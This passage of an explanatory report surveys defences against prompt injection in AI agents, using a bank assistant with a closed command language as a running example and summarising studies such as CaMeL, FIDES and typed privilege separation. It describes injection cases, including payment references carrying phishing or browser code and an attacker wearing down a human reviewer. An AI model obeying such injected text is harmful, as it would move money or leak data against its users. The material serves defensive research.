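The validator checks one command at a time, so it can miss harm caused by a sequence of valid commands. Ten transfers of 500 pounds would each be valid, but together they take 5,000 pounds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a computer assistant that can only find and move files. Both commands seem harmless, but an injection could make the assistant find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. To prevent such combinations, a program has to keep track of earlier commands and apply rules to them together, such as a daily transfer limit.

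A strict grammar can still include a command that is too powerful. The search engine Elasticsearch let users include scripts written in Groovy, a full programming language, in their search requests. Its developers tried to filter out dangerous scripts, but Momot and colleagues report that attackers could still run any code they liked on the server, and suggest that a small language made for the purpose would almost certainly have avoided this. Sassaman and colleagues argue more generally that designers should treat computing power as a privilege and grant it as sparingly as any other.

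A command can be too powerful even if it runs no code. If the bank allowed the command "Add *name* as a payee", an injection could add the attacker and then pay him. Both commands would be valid, and payments would no longer be limited to the five trusted payees. A closed slot protects the user only if an injection can't change the list of values it accepts, so the bank should keep changes to that list outside the assistant.

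The validator checks requests, but a stranger can get text to the model without making one, by putting it in the description of an incoming payment. In 2026 Blue41 described this attack on a European bank's AI assistant. When a customer asks about her transactions, the software retrieves the description and gives it to the model, which may then produce a phishing message without running any forbidden command. The phishing message appears inside the bank's own app and can mention real payments, so she has good reason to believe it.

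Injected text can also attack programs other than language models, such as web browsers. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) reports an attack on another bank's chatbot in which payment references or an uploaded PDF carried code for the customer's browser. When the customer asked the chatbot to list the month's transactions, the code could run and compromise her banking session. The bank quickly fixed the fault after Positive Security reported it. Poll classes such attacks as forwarding flaws, in which each program works as designed but one passes an outsider's text to another that can interpret it as code. A designer who adds an open slot therefore has to consider every program that will read its contents.

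### Authorisation and limits

Before running a command, a program must therefore check not only that the command belongs to the language, but also who is asking, whether the customer wanted this particular action, and how much the assistant has already done.

According to OWASP, an attacker can get past input validation by replacing one valid value with another that the application may use but the attacker may not. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example of a shop's chatbot, a user might try to return somebody else's order. The shop can require a login before such an action or block access to other customers' data for the whole session. The bank's 7,541 commands already have this protection if ordinary software fills in the account and card slots after the customer logs in.

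Checking what the customer wanted is harder, but a program can check where an action's values came from. In *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), a model first sees only the user's request and commits to a list of actions that change something. It cannot add to that list after reading emails or web pages. A program then allows each action only if the request states its recipient, amount, destination and any similar value, or the user confirms them. Injected text in an email therefore cannot add a payment or redirect one to a recipient the user didn't mention or confirm. A customer who writes only "pay my sister" has to confirm her name.

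CapLite does not constrain the wording of messages, so an injection can still affect an email's contents. It also trusts the user's whole request. If the bank's customer pastes the builder's email into her request, the program treats the names and amounts in that email as her own. *ROPE* (2026) describes a related method that labels each text the agent reads with its origin. Before the agent changes anything, a program checks whether each sensitive value came from a permitted source.

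Someone still has to write the rules. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) acknowledges that its mechanisms enforce a policy perfectly but cannot ensure that the policy is complete or correct. If the bank mistakenly sets its transfer limit at 50,000 pounds, the validator will still enforce that limit. Letting the agent's model write the rules brings back the original weakness. Xu and colleagues tested Progent, in which the model writes a policy and a program enforces it, with 15 models, and attacks got through on 14 of them.

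Asking a person to approve risky actions gives only limited protection. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, an attacker who controlled the model kept sending requests to a human reviewer. With no program checking the calls first, the attacker obtained a severe action in every trial. Even if the reviewer was assumed never to tire, the attacker succeeded in 92.6% of trials, because a small chance of a mistake adds up over many requests. Capping the number of approval requests per session limits the attacker's chances. These results depend on assumptions about how often reviewers make mistakes, but any system that allows unlimited attempts has the same problem.

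David C passes on the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger who sends the customer one pound has no right to move her money or freeze her cards, so a model that reads his payment reference should not be able to do either.

### Rules in a program and rules in a prompt

A bank could also list the four commands in the system prompt and tell the model to use nothing else. This assistant might look the same in a demonstration as one with a validator, but the list would only be more text in the model's input, and the model might not follow it.

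Aljumaily and colleagues compared the two approaches on two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. A warning in the prompt reduced the share of attacks that the models obeyed from 67% to 65% for the smaller model, and from 86% to 55% for the larger one. Marking the untrusted text and adding a detector reduced it further, to 12% and 0%, but the attacks did not adapt to the defence. With the strictest program, the models still proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of trials, and the program let through 1.3% and 7.7%. Current models resist injection much better than these two, so the percentages will not apply to them, but the program's rules, unlike the warning, do not depend on the model's resistance.

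A designer can tell which kind of restriction a system has by imagining that an attacker types the model's output by hand. At a bank with a validator, the attacker can only choose among 7,541 commands, while at a bank that relies on the prompt, he can do anything the assistant's tools allow.

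## How have AI agents with closed channels performed in tests?

A closed language limits both what an attacker can achieve and what the agent can do for its user, so researchers usually report two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, normally with no attack under way, so an agent that refused every request would score zero on both measures.

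Unlike the bank's assistant, most of the agents in these tests accept the user's request as free text and trust it. They instead restrict what a model that reads emails, web pages or bug reports can pass to the component that chooses the next action. The results therefore concern indirect injection and don't show how well a model turns a customer's words into one of four commands.

### A model that only selects actions

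The action-selector pattern is the closest to the bank's design. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare its model to a "switch" statement, which runs one of several listed pieces of code depending on a value. The model reads the message and picks one of the listed actions. An action can also be a template, such as a database query with gaps for the model to fill, like the slots in the bank's commands.

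One case study is a furniture retailer's chatbot that answers questions about prices, opening hours and returns, and can file a return, schedule an installation or cancel an order. The retailer's two main worries are that a customer might paste in a malicious prompt that leaks her own data, and that a prankster might get the chatbot to make an embarrassing remark and publish a screenshot. A simple remedy is a classifier that decides whether each message is about furniture. But it classifies each message as a whole, so an unrelated request can get through alongside a furniture question.

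With an action selector, the retailer instead keeps a list of requests that an honest customer might make. Software compares the meaning of the incoming message with that of each entry and runs the entry that matches. A manipulated message might match the wrong entry, but every entry should be safe to run.

If a model writes the reply, the customer's message could still influence the wording. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prevent this by deleting the message before the model writes the reply, which they call context minimisation. In their example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The system turns the message into a database query for the latest offers and then removes the message. The model that writes the reply receives only the query and its results, not the discount instruction.

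The furniture chatbot can no longer help with an honest request that its developers didn't foresee, unless the request resembles one on the list. Because the message is deleted, the reply also can't reflect anything that the query left out. A customer who asks for the price of a sofa, and mentions that she is replacing one that arrived damaged, will get the price and nothing about the damage.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider the pattern for an assistant that finds and sorts files. They conclude that most of the work would move into designing the commands, and that the assistant would lose most of its ability to search by meaning. The chatbot and the file assistant are the only two of their ten case studies for which they list the pattern as an option. They assess all these designs by argument, so they give no utility or attack figures for the pattern.

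### Numbers and choices instead of text

Jacob and colleagues tested their design, type-directed privilege separation, on three tasks in which the right action depends on what a stranger has written. One model reads the untrusted text and another acts, and only numbers and fixed choices can pass from the first to the second. Text can pass freely in the other direction because the reading model cannot act on it.

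The shopping agent works in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. WebShop has no reviews, so the researchers had GPT-4o write some. In the protected version, the reading model rates each review in whole numbers from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The buying model sees the median of each rating and the number of reviews. The test used 500 shopping requests with five runs each, and a request succeeded if the agent earned the full score in three of the five.

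The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. The reading model converts the other person's emails into a list of suggested times, each chosen from the week's one-hour slots. It also puts the meeting description into an opaque variable, whose contents go into the calendar entry without the acting model seeing them. The researchers simulated 100 pairs of people. An attack succeeded if private details from the user's calendar appeared in any email the agent sent.

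The software agent repairs bugs in real open-source projects, using 180 problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. Its protected version has more stages:

1. The reading model studies the bug report and the code. It returns a bug category from a list of about 50, the expected size of the repair, and a list of suspicious places in the code. Each place consists of a file number, a first and last line, and a role, such as "suspected to contain the bug".
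2. A planning model, which never sees the report, examines a clean copy of the code and writes three repair plans in ordinary English.
3. A judging model, which does see the report, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
4. The acting model receives the typed values and the winning plan, and writes the repair.

The judge can choose between three plans, so even a judge under an attacker's control could pass on less than two bits.

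| Task | Model | Utility, unprotected | Utility, protected | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The gains in the first two rows are three shopping requests and one meeting, which is best read as no change. In the third row, the protected agent fixed 42 fewer bugs than the unprotected agent, a drop of about a third.

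The shopping and calendar agents lost nothing because they need little from the text. A shopper mostly wants to know whether reviewers liked the product, and a number can express that. A meeting time is already a choice from a list. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss in bug fixing to the importance of natural language in real bug reports. Suppose a user reports that a function should return an empty list instead of an error when the input is blank. The typed values can identify the function and classify the fault as an incorrect return value, but they can't express what the function should return, so the planning model has to guess that from the code. The researchers excluded 65 feature requests, on which the agent would probably have done worse, since a missing feature has no faulty lines to identify.

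Jacob and colleagues compare the 45% with the 48% that Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, scored on the benchmark without protection. They expect better models to narrow the gap. A better model can guess more accurately, but it can't recover information that the types exclude.

Somebody also has to decide which values to pass. Two numbers were enough for shopping, but for bug fixing the researchers set aside 52 problems for development and needed considerable testing before they settled on a schema, the list of fields and permitted values. The scores therefore reflect both the method and the researchers' skill at designing schemas, and a company that wanted its agent to do a fourth task would have to design another schema. Jacob and colleagues suggest automating this work but do not attempt it.

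The zeros in the last column follow from the design, and the researchers ran the attacks only to confirm them. Each task had one fixed attack text, which contained an instruction. The researchers did not test false information, which the guarantee does not cover because a false value can have the right type. A dishonest bug report could direct the agent to a file with no bug, and the agent might then damage working code. The shopping agent uses medians, so one dishonest review among ten will barely change the result, but an attacker who writes six of the ten can set it.

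### Separating the agents or structuring the output

A typed channel splits the agent in two and restricts what passes between the halves. Cheng and Tsao (2026), of the security company Trend Micro, tested these two measures separately in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for agents with many tools. The agent they tested had to summarise emails or answer questions about them, and the emails contained text meant to make it send an unauthorised message.

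The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, an earlier public contest against older models. Cheng and Tsao took 22,899 different texts that had succeeded there and tried them on a single undefended agent running gpt-5-mini. Only 649 worked, or 2.8%. They then ran those 649 against three defended versions:

| Version | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, which first writes a summary with fixed fields | 92 | 14.2% |
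| Two agents, with a free-form summary passing between them | 2 | 0.3% |
| Two agents, with fixed fields | 0 | 0% |

In the two-agent versions, one agent (the reader) sees the emails but can't send any, and the other (the actor) can send emails but sees only the reader's summary. This split accounts for most of the improvement. The exact factor of improvement is less certain, because the 649 attacks were selected for having succeeded against the undefended agent, which sets its rate at 100%. Models vary from run to run, so some of the attacks might have failed on a second attempt against the same agent. Cheng and Tsao do not report repeating that test.

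Their structured summary was not a closed channel in Jacob and colleagues' sense, because one field, a summary of the body, was free text. The other fields held the sender, the subject and any action items. Injected content still reached 63.7% of the summaries. A filter checked for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and familiar attack phrases, but during the experiment it only logged matches and let every summary through.

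In most runs, then, the actor received something from the attacker and could send email, but didn't do what the attacker wanted. Cheng and Tsao describe the defence as working regardless of what the model does. That is true of the reader, which has no tool for sending email, but whether the actor resisted the attack depended on the model. They acknowledge not testing attacks written to work even after being summarised.

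### Letting text through and tracking its origin

Many ordinary requests require moving free text from one place to another. For example, if a user asks an agent to send her manager a summary of today's emails, the agent can't pick that summary from a fixed list of choices. CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, let free text move by recording where each piece came from and restricting what it can influence.

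*CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of CaMeL, describes how CaMeL works. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. If a step requires understanding untrusted text, a quarantined model without tools processes it, and the interpreter stores the answer in a variable without passing it to the privileged model. Each value has tags that record its sources and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against a policy and allows or denies the call.

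The program would fetch the emails, have the quarantined model summarise them, and send the summary to the manager. An injection could distort the summary, but it couldn't add a recipient or a further step. If the program has branches, untrusted data may determine which one runs, but every branch was written before the data arrived.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe FIDES, which they developed at Microsoft. FIDES plans one step at a time. It labels data as trusted or untrusted, and treats anything derived from both as untrusted. It also tracks who may read each piece of data. If Ann, Bob and Cleo may read one document and Bob, Cleo and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cleo may read a text based on both. FIDES stores untrusted results in variables, as CaMeL does, but the planning model may open a variable when it needs the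 contents. After that, the model's decisions count as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as payments.

FIDES can also include a closed channel, in which constrained decoding limits the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a list. The policy can then place fewer restrictions on that answer than on a sentence. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the version they tested because most tasks in their benchmark didn't require it. The scores for FIDES therefore come from tracking and hiding text, without the closed channel.

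#### FIDES and its successor

The benchmark was AgentDojo, a set of 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging applications, with planted injections. Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o and checked the successful attacks by hand. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, which could still open a variable and carry on. With the checks, no attack succeeded against either. The utility figures, with no attack under way, show what the checks cost:

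| Application | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging (Slack) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text recovered part of the loss in three of the four applications. In the travel application, the policy already let many tools run after the agent had read untrusted text, so the ordinary agent lost nothing. GPT-4o also often failed to use the variables correctly there. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES's travel score rose to 68%.

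Much of the performance loss on the banking tasks will remain even with a better model. Many of these tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. The policy blocks this by design because it can't distinguish legitimate instructions in a file from injected ones.

The absence of successful attacks also depends on how the fields were labelled. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This gives an experiment a clear baseline, but designers of a working system would have to decide which fields to distrust without a list of the attacks.

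Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such utility figures make the defences look worse than they are. In practice, an undefended agent must ask its user before every consequential action, whereas a defended one must ask only when an action breaks the policy. The researchers therefore counted the tasks each agent completed without approval. With the model o3-mini on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks this way, FIDES 50.1%, and Prudentia, their successor to FIDES, 59.1%.

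Prudentia gives the planning model the policies so that the model can avoid breaking them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks with about 19 approvals across the whole benchmark, and FIDES completed 75.7% with about 37. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user would reject every malicious action, which is doubtful because the simulated reviewers described earlier let attacks through when the requests kept coming.

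Prudentia was also tested on WASP, which uses simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia also completed more of the legitimate tasks in nearly every setting, because planted instructions did not distract it. However, WASP has only two legitimate tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither requires the agent to read untrusted text to choose its next step.

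#### CaMeL with newer models

The most recent figures for CaMeL are from October 2026. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which one agent delegates work to others. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and ran 949 attacks per model in three set-ups: without CaMeL, with CaMeL inside each agent, and with their extension, multi-CaMeL.

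| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

The few attacks that got past CaMeL occurred where one agent passed untrusted text to another as part of an instruction. Like a parameterised query, Multi-CaMeL separates instructions from data. It splits each message between agents into a trusted instruction and a set of variables, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

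GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without a defence, so the benchmark can't measure any security benefit from CaMeL for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this score doesn't mean the model is immune, since a large public competition produced successful attacks against every leading model tested. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and nobody adapted them to the defence or the model. Even for multi-CaMeL, no successes in 949 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4% on attacks of the same kind. The argument for a lower rate relies on the design, which the current software doesn't fully implement. The interpreter can miss some cases in which untrusted data affects a value indirectly, by determining which branch of the program runs.

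The utility tests used 112 industrial maintenance tasks from AssetOpsBench, leaving out 29 that no agent could complete as written. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered utility by 21.6 percentage points on average across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points across the five models and 0.85 points for the two strongest. These tests ran CaMeL with no data policies enabled, so a system that also restricted who could receive which data might lose more utility.

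Most of the failures occurred because the privileged model has to finish its program before it receives any data. An ordinary agent can add a step partway through a task if it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already provides for it. In several runs, an agent couldn't find data for the machine or dates requested and returned data for similar ones, and the program continued with the wrong figures. CaMeL also needs more preparation. The researchers had to add the exact format of each tool's results to its description, because the privileged model can't work out the format from the results themselves. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than lightweight defences such as filters, because it writes whole programs where other agents write a single tool call.

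#### Other successors

Several projects try to reduce these drawbacks or strengthen the checks. *APPA* (2026) starts with a standard single agent and creates isolated branches only when needed, so developers don't have to split every system permanently in two. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan before running it.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and tries to do the same with FIDES. FIDES failed at first because it hid every result in a variable, which left the planning model with no information about the screen. The researchers then let the model read yes-or-no values, a closed channel of one bit. But with unlimited yes-or-no queries about the same hidden text, the model could eventually reconstruct all of it, so they also had to cap the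 number of steps.

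## How accurately can a language model translate free requests into a closed language?

Even without an attacker, a model that translates free requests into a closed language can produce the wrong command. How often this happens seems to depend more on how much the user leaves out of the request than on the design of the closed language.

### From request to command

The system handles the customer's earlier request, "send Maya the fifty quid I owe her, from my current account", in four steps:

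1. **Retrieve.** Software collects the vocabulary that the request might need. The bank's whole vocabulary fits into the model's input. An organisation with thousands of entries has to search for the relevant ones.
2. **Generate.** The model receives the request and the vocabulary, and writes "Transfer 50 pounds from the current account to Maya".
3. **Validate.** The validator checks that this is one of the 7,541 permitted requests.
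4. **Execute, ask or refuse.** If the command passes, the system runs it or first asks the customer to confirm it. If it fails, the system can return the error to the model for another attempt, ask the customer a question, or refuse.

A mistake in the first step causes errors in the later ones. If the search doesn't find Maya, the model can only fail or name somebody else.

### Constrained decoding

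A designer can also build the grammar into the second step with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the grammar as the model generates its output. Shin, Lin and colleagues did this in *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers* (2021) with a function that takes the text so far and returns every token that could come next in a permitted sentence. The same function determines where a command ends, because after the last word it returns only an end marker (*Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained On Code*, 2021).

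Suppose a customer asks to send 50 pounds from her current account to "Mya", and the model has reached the payee's name. If each name is one token, the model might give "Mya" a probability of 60%, "Maya" 30%, and the other four saved payees 10% between them. Mya is not a saved payee, so the decoder blocks that name and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, 40%, which raises "Maya" to 75%. The decoder will probably choose "Maya", which corrects the name if the customer misspelt it but is the wrong payee if she meant someone else. The validator will accept the result in either case.

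Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that blocking tokens cannot make the right answer less likely, provided that the constraint permits that answer. Let Zₜ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t along the way to the right answer Y*. Constrained decoding changes the probability of Y* from P(Y*) to

P(Y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

Every Z is at most 1, so the probability stays the same or rises. The proof does not apply if the constraint excludes the right answer, because the model then cannot produce it.

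This happens whenever a customer asks for something the bank's language lacks, such as "Cancel my gym's direct debit". The model's probabilities for the first word of the command might be:

| First word | Before blocking | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | 90% | 0% |
| List | 5% | 50% |
| Transfer | 3% | 30% |
| Freeze | 1.5% | 15% |
| Show | 0.5% | 5% |

The model gave nearly all its probability to a word that the grammar forbids, so the decoder had to choose between four irrelevant commands using the small probabilities that remained. If it samples in proportion to these probabilities, it will begin a transfer three times in ten. To avoid this, the designer needs to add a fifth command, "None of these", which does nothing.

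Even this option may come too late. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) points out that the decoder blocks tokens one step at a time, without checking where the permitted ones lead. If the customer writes "Freeze everything", the model may begin with "Freeze", which the grammar allows. The decoder then blocks "everything", so the model has to choose one of her two cards. Constrained decoding guarantees a valid command, which can hide the fact that no valid command fits the request. Without it, the model would have written "Freeze everything", the validator would have rejected it, and the bank could have told the customer it couldn't help.

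### Does a fixed format harm reasoning?

Researchers disagree about whether models reason less well when they have to answer in a fixed format. Lee and colleagues tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing, with answers in free text or in one of four formats, including JSON, a common notation for structured data. On the reasoning tasks, all six open-weight models (which anyone can download) lost accuracy on average. Asking for the format reduced accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it with constrained decoding reduced it by another 1.6. Three newer closed models lost almost no accuracy when the format was only requested. Most of the loss disappeared when a model answered freely and then converted its answer to the format in a second pass.

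*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the loss of accuracy to enforcing a format rather than asking for it. In its tests, asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing the format lowered it by 1.2 points on one model, 4.4 on another and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and the expected format were the same for both.

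These results are easier to reconcile if we consider whether the model reasons before or while writing in the constrained format. Nguyen and colleagues' proof assumes that the model has finished reasoning and only has to state its answer. The proof does not cover a model that must reason inside the format, and they acknowledge that constraints on the reasoning itself can help or harm. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes how a small model may have to fit its intermediate steps into field names and quoted strings designed for software, and can end up with a wrong answer in a valid format. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) therefore lets the model reason freely and constrains only the final answer, which takes 5 to 20 extra tokens.

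A bank's designer can do the same, and most of the bank's requests need little reasoning. Lee and colleagues also warn against applying their results to function calls, where the grammar supplies part of the correct answer. One of their findings is still a concern for designers of a controlled English. GPT-5.4 nano performed well with an enforced JSON format, but its mathematics score fell by 59 points when the researchers enforced a grammar for XML, another data notation. It filled the answer field with placeholders instead of calculating. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model on JSON only. A new controlled language would be even less familiar to a model, so its designer should compare accuracy with and without enforcement before relying on enforcement.

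### Controlled English first, logic second

Semantic parsing expresses the meaning of an ordinary sentence in a formal notation that a program can run. Shin and colleagues argued that language models write English better than logical notation, because the models learned mostly from ordinary text. The researchers therefore had the model paraphrase each request into a controlled English, which a grammar then mechanically converted into logic. For example, a question about which meetings Alice is attending on 2 January becomes "meeting whose date is jan 2 and whose attendee is alice", which the grammar turns into a database query.

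They tested the method on Overnight, a collection of 13,682 questions about eight subjects, such as calendars, recipes and basketball. GPT-3 had 200 examples per subject to draw on, and an answer counted as correct if the query returned the right result. The average scores across the eight subjects were:

| GPT-3's output | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Logical notation | 51% | 66% |
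| Controlled English | 63% | 77% |

Controlled English and constrained decoding each added more than ten points. Some of the gain from constrained decoding may come from a wider search, since the constrained runs kept ten candidate outputs at each step and the unconstrained runs kept one. The benefit was smaller for BART, a model that the researchers trained further on the same examples. It scored 76% with both measures and 72% with neither.

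Overnight paid people to reword sentences generated from its grammar, so every question in the dataset has a counterpart in the closed language. It therefore doesn't test whether a model can recognize requests that the language can't express, which a bank's model would need to do.

In 2023, Lehmann, Gattogi and colleagues applied the idea to a much larger vocabulary in *Language Models as Controlled Natural Language Semantic Parsers*. They used Wikidata, a knowledge graph (a database that stores facts as links between things) with more than 100 million things and about 10,000 kinds of link. Programmers query it in a formal language called SPARQL, which the researchers compared with two CNLs, SQUALL and Sparklis. In SQUALL, the question "What was the first movie that featured 50 Cent?" becomes, without its brackets, "which film has cast member 50 Cent and has the lowest publication date?"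 SQUALL looks more like the English that models learn from, but it is very rare in their training data, while SPARQL is common, so it was not obvious which language a model would handle better.

Lehmann and colleagues wrote 550 questions out in all three languages. A larger study by much of the same team, Bhandiwad, Gattogi and colleagues, in *Bridging Language Models and Knowledge Graphs with Controlled Natural Languages*, appeared in a journal in March 2026. It used 1,000 questions, 700 for training and 300 for testing. A translation normally counted as correct if it returned the same answer as the reference query. The researchers also wrote each language in two versions, one with readable names, such as "film", and one with Wikidata's codes, such as Q11424. The four larger models scored:

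| Model | SQUALL, names | SPARQL, names | SQUALL, codes | SPARQL, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B Beta | 58% | 53% | 50% | 44% |
| Mistral-v0.2 | 58% | 50% | 47% | 44% |
| Yi-6B | 53% | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48% | 46% | 42% | 29% |

Bhandiwad and colleagues report that the controlled language, SQUALL, scored 14 to 19 points higher than SPARQL, but that comparison used names in SQUALL and codes in SPARQL. When both languages use names, SQUALL leads by only 2 to 8 points. Replacing codes with names added 6 to 17 points in either language, so readable names helped at least as much as English-like grammar.

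The same caution applies to the savings in training data. With about 200 training examples, Zephyr scored 45% in SQUALL with names, slightly more than in SPARQL with codes with 700 examples. Without any training, GPT-3.5 scored 7% in SPARQL and 0% in SQUALL, which it had presumably rarely seen. A company that invents its own controlled language will therefore probably need to supply training examples.

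The study's newest model dates from November 2023, and current models would probably score higher in every column. Its error analysis will probably stay relevant for longer. Zephyr got 127 of the 300 test questions wrong in SQUALL with names. Only 17 of these failed mainly because SQUALL's converter could not parse the query, an error that constrained decoding prevents. Another seven were correct answers that the scoring program marked wrong. The other 103 were mostly mistakes of meaning, such as choosing the James Bond films when the question was about the books.

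Neither study tested ACE, and the questions only looked up facts. The researchers also left out yes-or-no questions because Sparklis cannot express them.

### From help-desk requests to access rules

In *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)*, Wessner, Meuser and colleagues (2026) studied requests that change a system's configuration. When a university employee writes "I need to do experiments with the robot arm", a language model has to turn this into a rule that specifies whether to permit or deny access, for whom, to which service and from which devices. The rule can also include an expiry date and a time of day. The people responsible for the two departments concerned then approve the rule, and an ordinary program, not the model, updates the configuration.

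The researchers interviewed network staff at three universities, studied 100 real help-desk messages, and then built an artificial university with about 1,000 users, 1,000 devices and 570 services. Five network experts who had not designed the system devised 50 scenarios. The benchmark has nine wordings of each scenario, one for each combination of three levels of abstraction and three writing styles, for a total of 450 requests. A "contextless" message, the least abstract, includes every identifier. A "context-sensitive" message uses phrases such as "our gitlab server", and an "interpretive" message only implies what should change, as in "gitlab is not working".

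An answer counted only if it matched the expected rule exactly. The 17 models ranged from 24.2% to 96.9%. These five show the pattern:

| Model | All requests | Contextless | Context-sensitive | Interpretive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.9% | 100% | 96.0% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 95.8% | 98.7% | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 98.7% | 78.7% | 72.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.1% | 96.0% | 49.3% | 32.0% |
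| Falcon 3 10B | 24.2% | 52.7% | 14.0% | 6.0% |

Gemma's scores show most clearly that writing a valid rule is easier than working out missing information. Gemma was nearly always right when the message supplied the identifiers, but it was wrong about half the time when it had to work them out from a phrase, and wrong about two-thirds of the time when the message only implied the change. To interpret "our gitlab server", the model has to find out which department the writer belongs to and which server that department uses. To interpret "Gitlab is not working", it also has to infer that the writer lacks permission. The models had difficulty with missing information rather than untidy writing, since greetings and irrelevant sentences made no measurable difference.

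The table's scores come from a version of the university with 252 entries, each a user, device or service. When the researchers enlarged it, GPT-4.1 remained accurate at ten times the size, but Llama's accuracy fell below 20% at about eight times, the largest size they tested it on. They then added a retrieval step, which converts each message and each entry into a list of numbers representing its meaning and selects the entries closest to the message. This raised Llama's accuracy above 80% at the larger sizes, and the best result with retrieval was 98.7%. Retrieving the four closest entries of each kind included the right user and service in more than 97.5% of cases, and retrieving 28 included them in every case.

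#### What 97% means

At 97% accuracy, 10,000 requests produce 300 wrong commands. If every message were as indirect as "gitlab is not working", GPT-4.1 would produce 530, since its accuracy on such messages is 94.7%. If errors are independent, a customer who makes 20 requests at 97% accuracy has a 46% chance of at least one wrong command (1 − 0.97²⁰).

Newer models may well do better than GPT-4.1, which is more than a year old. But the benchmark excluded adversarial requests and requests that no rule could satisfy, so a real help desk would see additional errors. How many would depend on how many of its messages fall outside the language.

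### Four kinds of honest error

The bank's assistant can mistranslate a request in four ways, and the validator accepts the result every time:

| Error | The customer writes | The model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong command | "What did I spend from my current account in May?" | Show the balance of the current account |
| Wrong value | "Send Maya fifteen pounds from my current account" | Transfer 50 pounds from the current account to Maya |
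| Dropped condition | "Send Maya 50 pounds from my current account if my salary has arrived" | Transfer 50 pounds from the current account to Maya |
| Silent guess | "Freeze my card" | Freeze the credit card |

Wessner and colleagues ran two wordings of one scenario 100 times each and found wrong values and dropped conditions. The first wording asked for a named employee to have access from his PC to the server for code deployment. GPT-4.1 was right in 99 runs, but Qwen3.5 chose the wrong server in 73. The second wording mentioned only that a lab technician had written some programs on his PC and wanted to deploy them. Qwen3.5 was right in 78 of these runs and GPT-4.1 in 38. In 60 runs, GPT-4.1 left out the restriction to the technician's PC, which gave wider access than the message implied. Results also varied between runs of the same request, which is a problem in itself.

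None of the bank's four commands can express the condition about the salary, so the model has to drop the condition or refuse the request. Silent guesses by the model are easier to prevent, because a program can check whether the customer's message mentioned a credit card.

### Reading the command back

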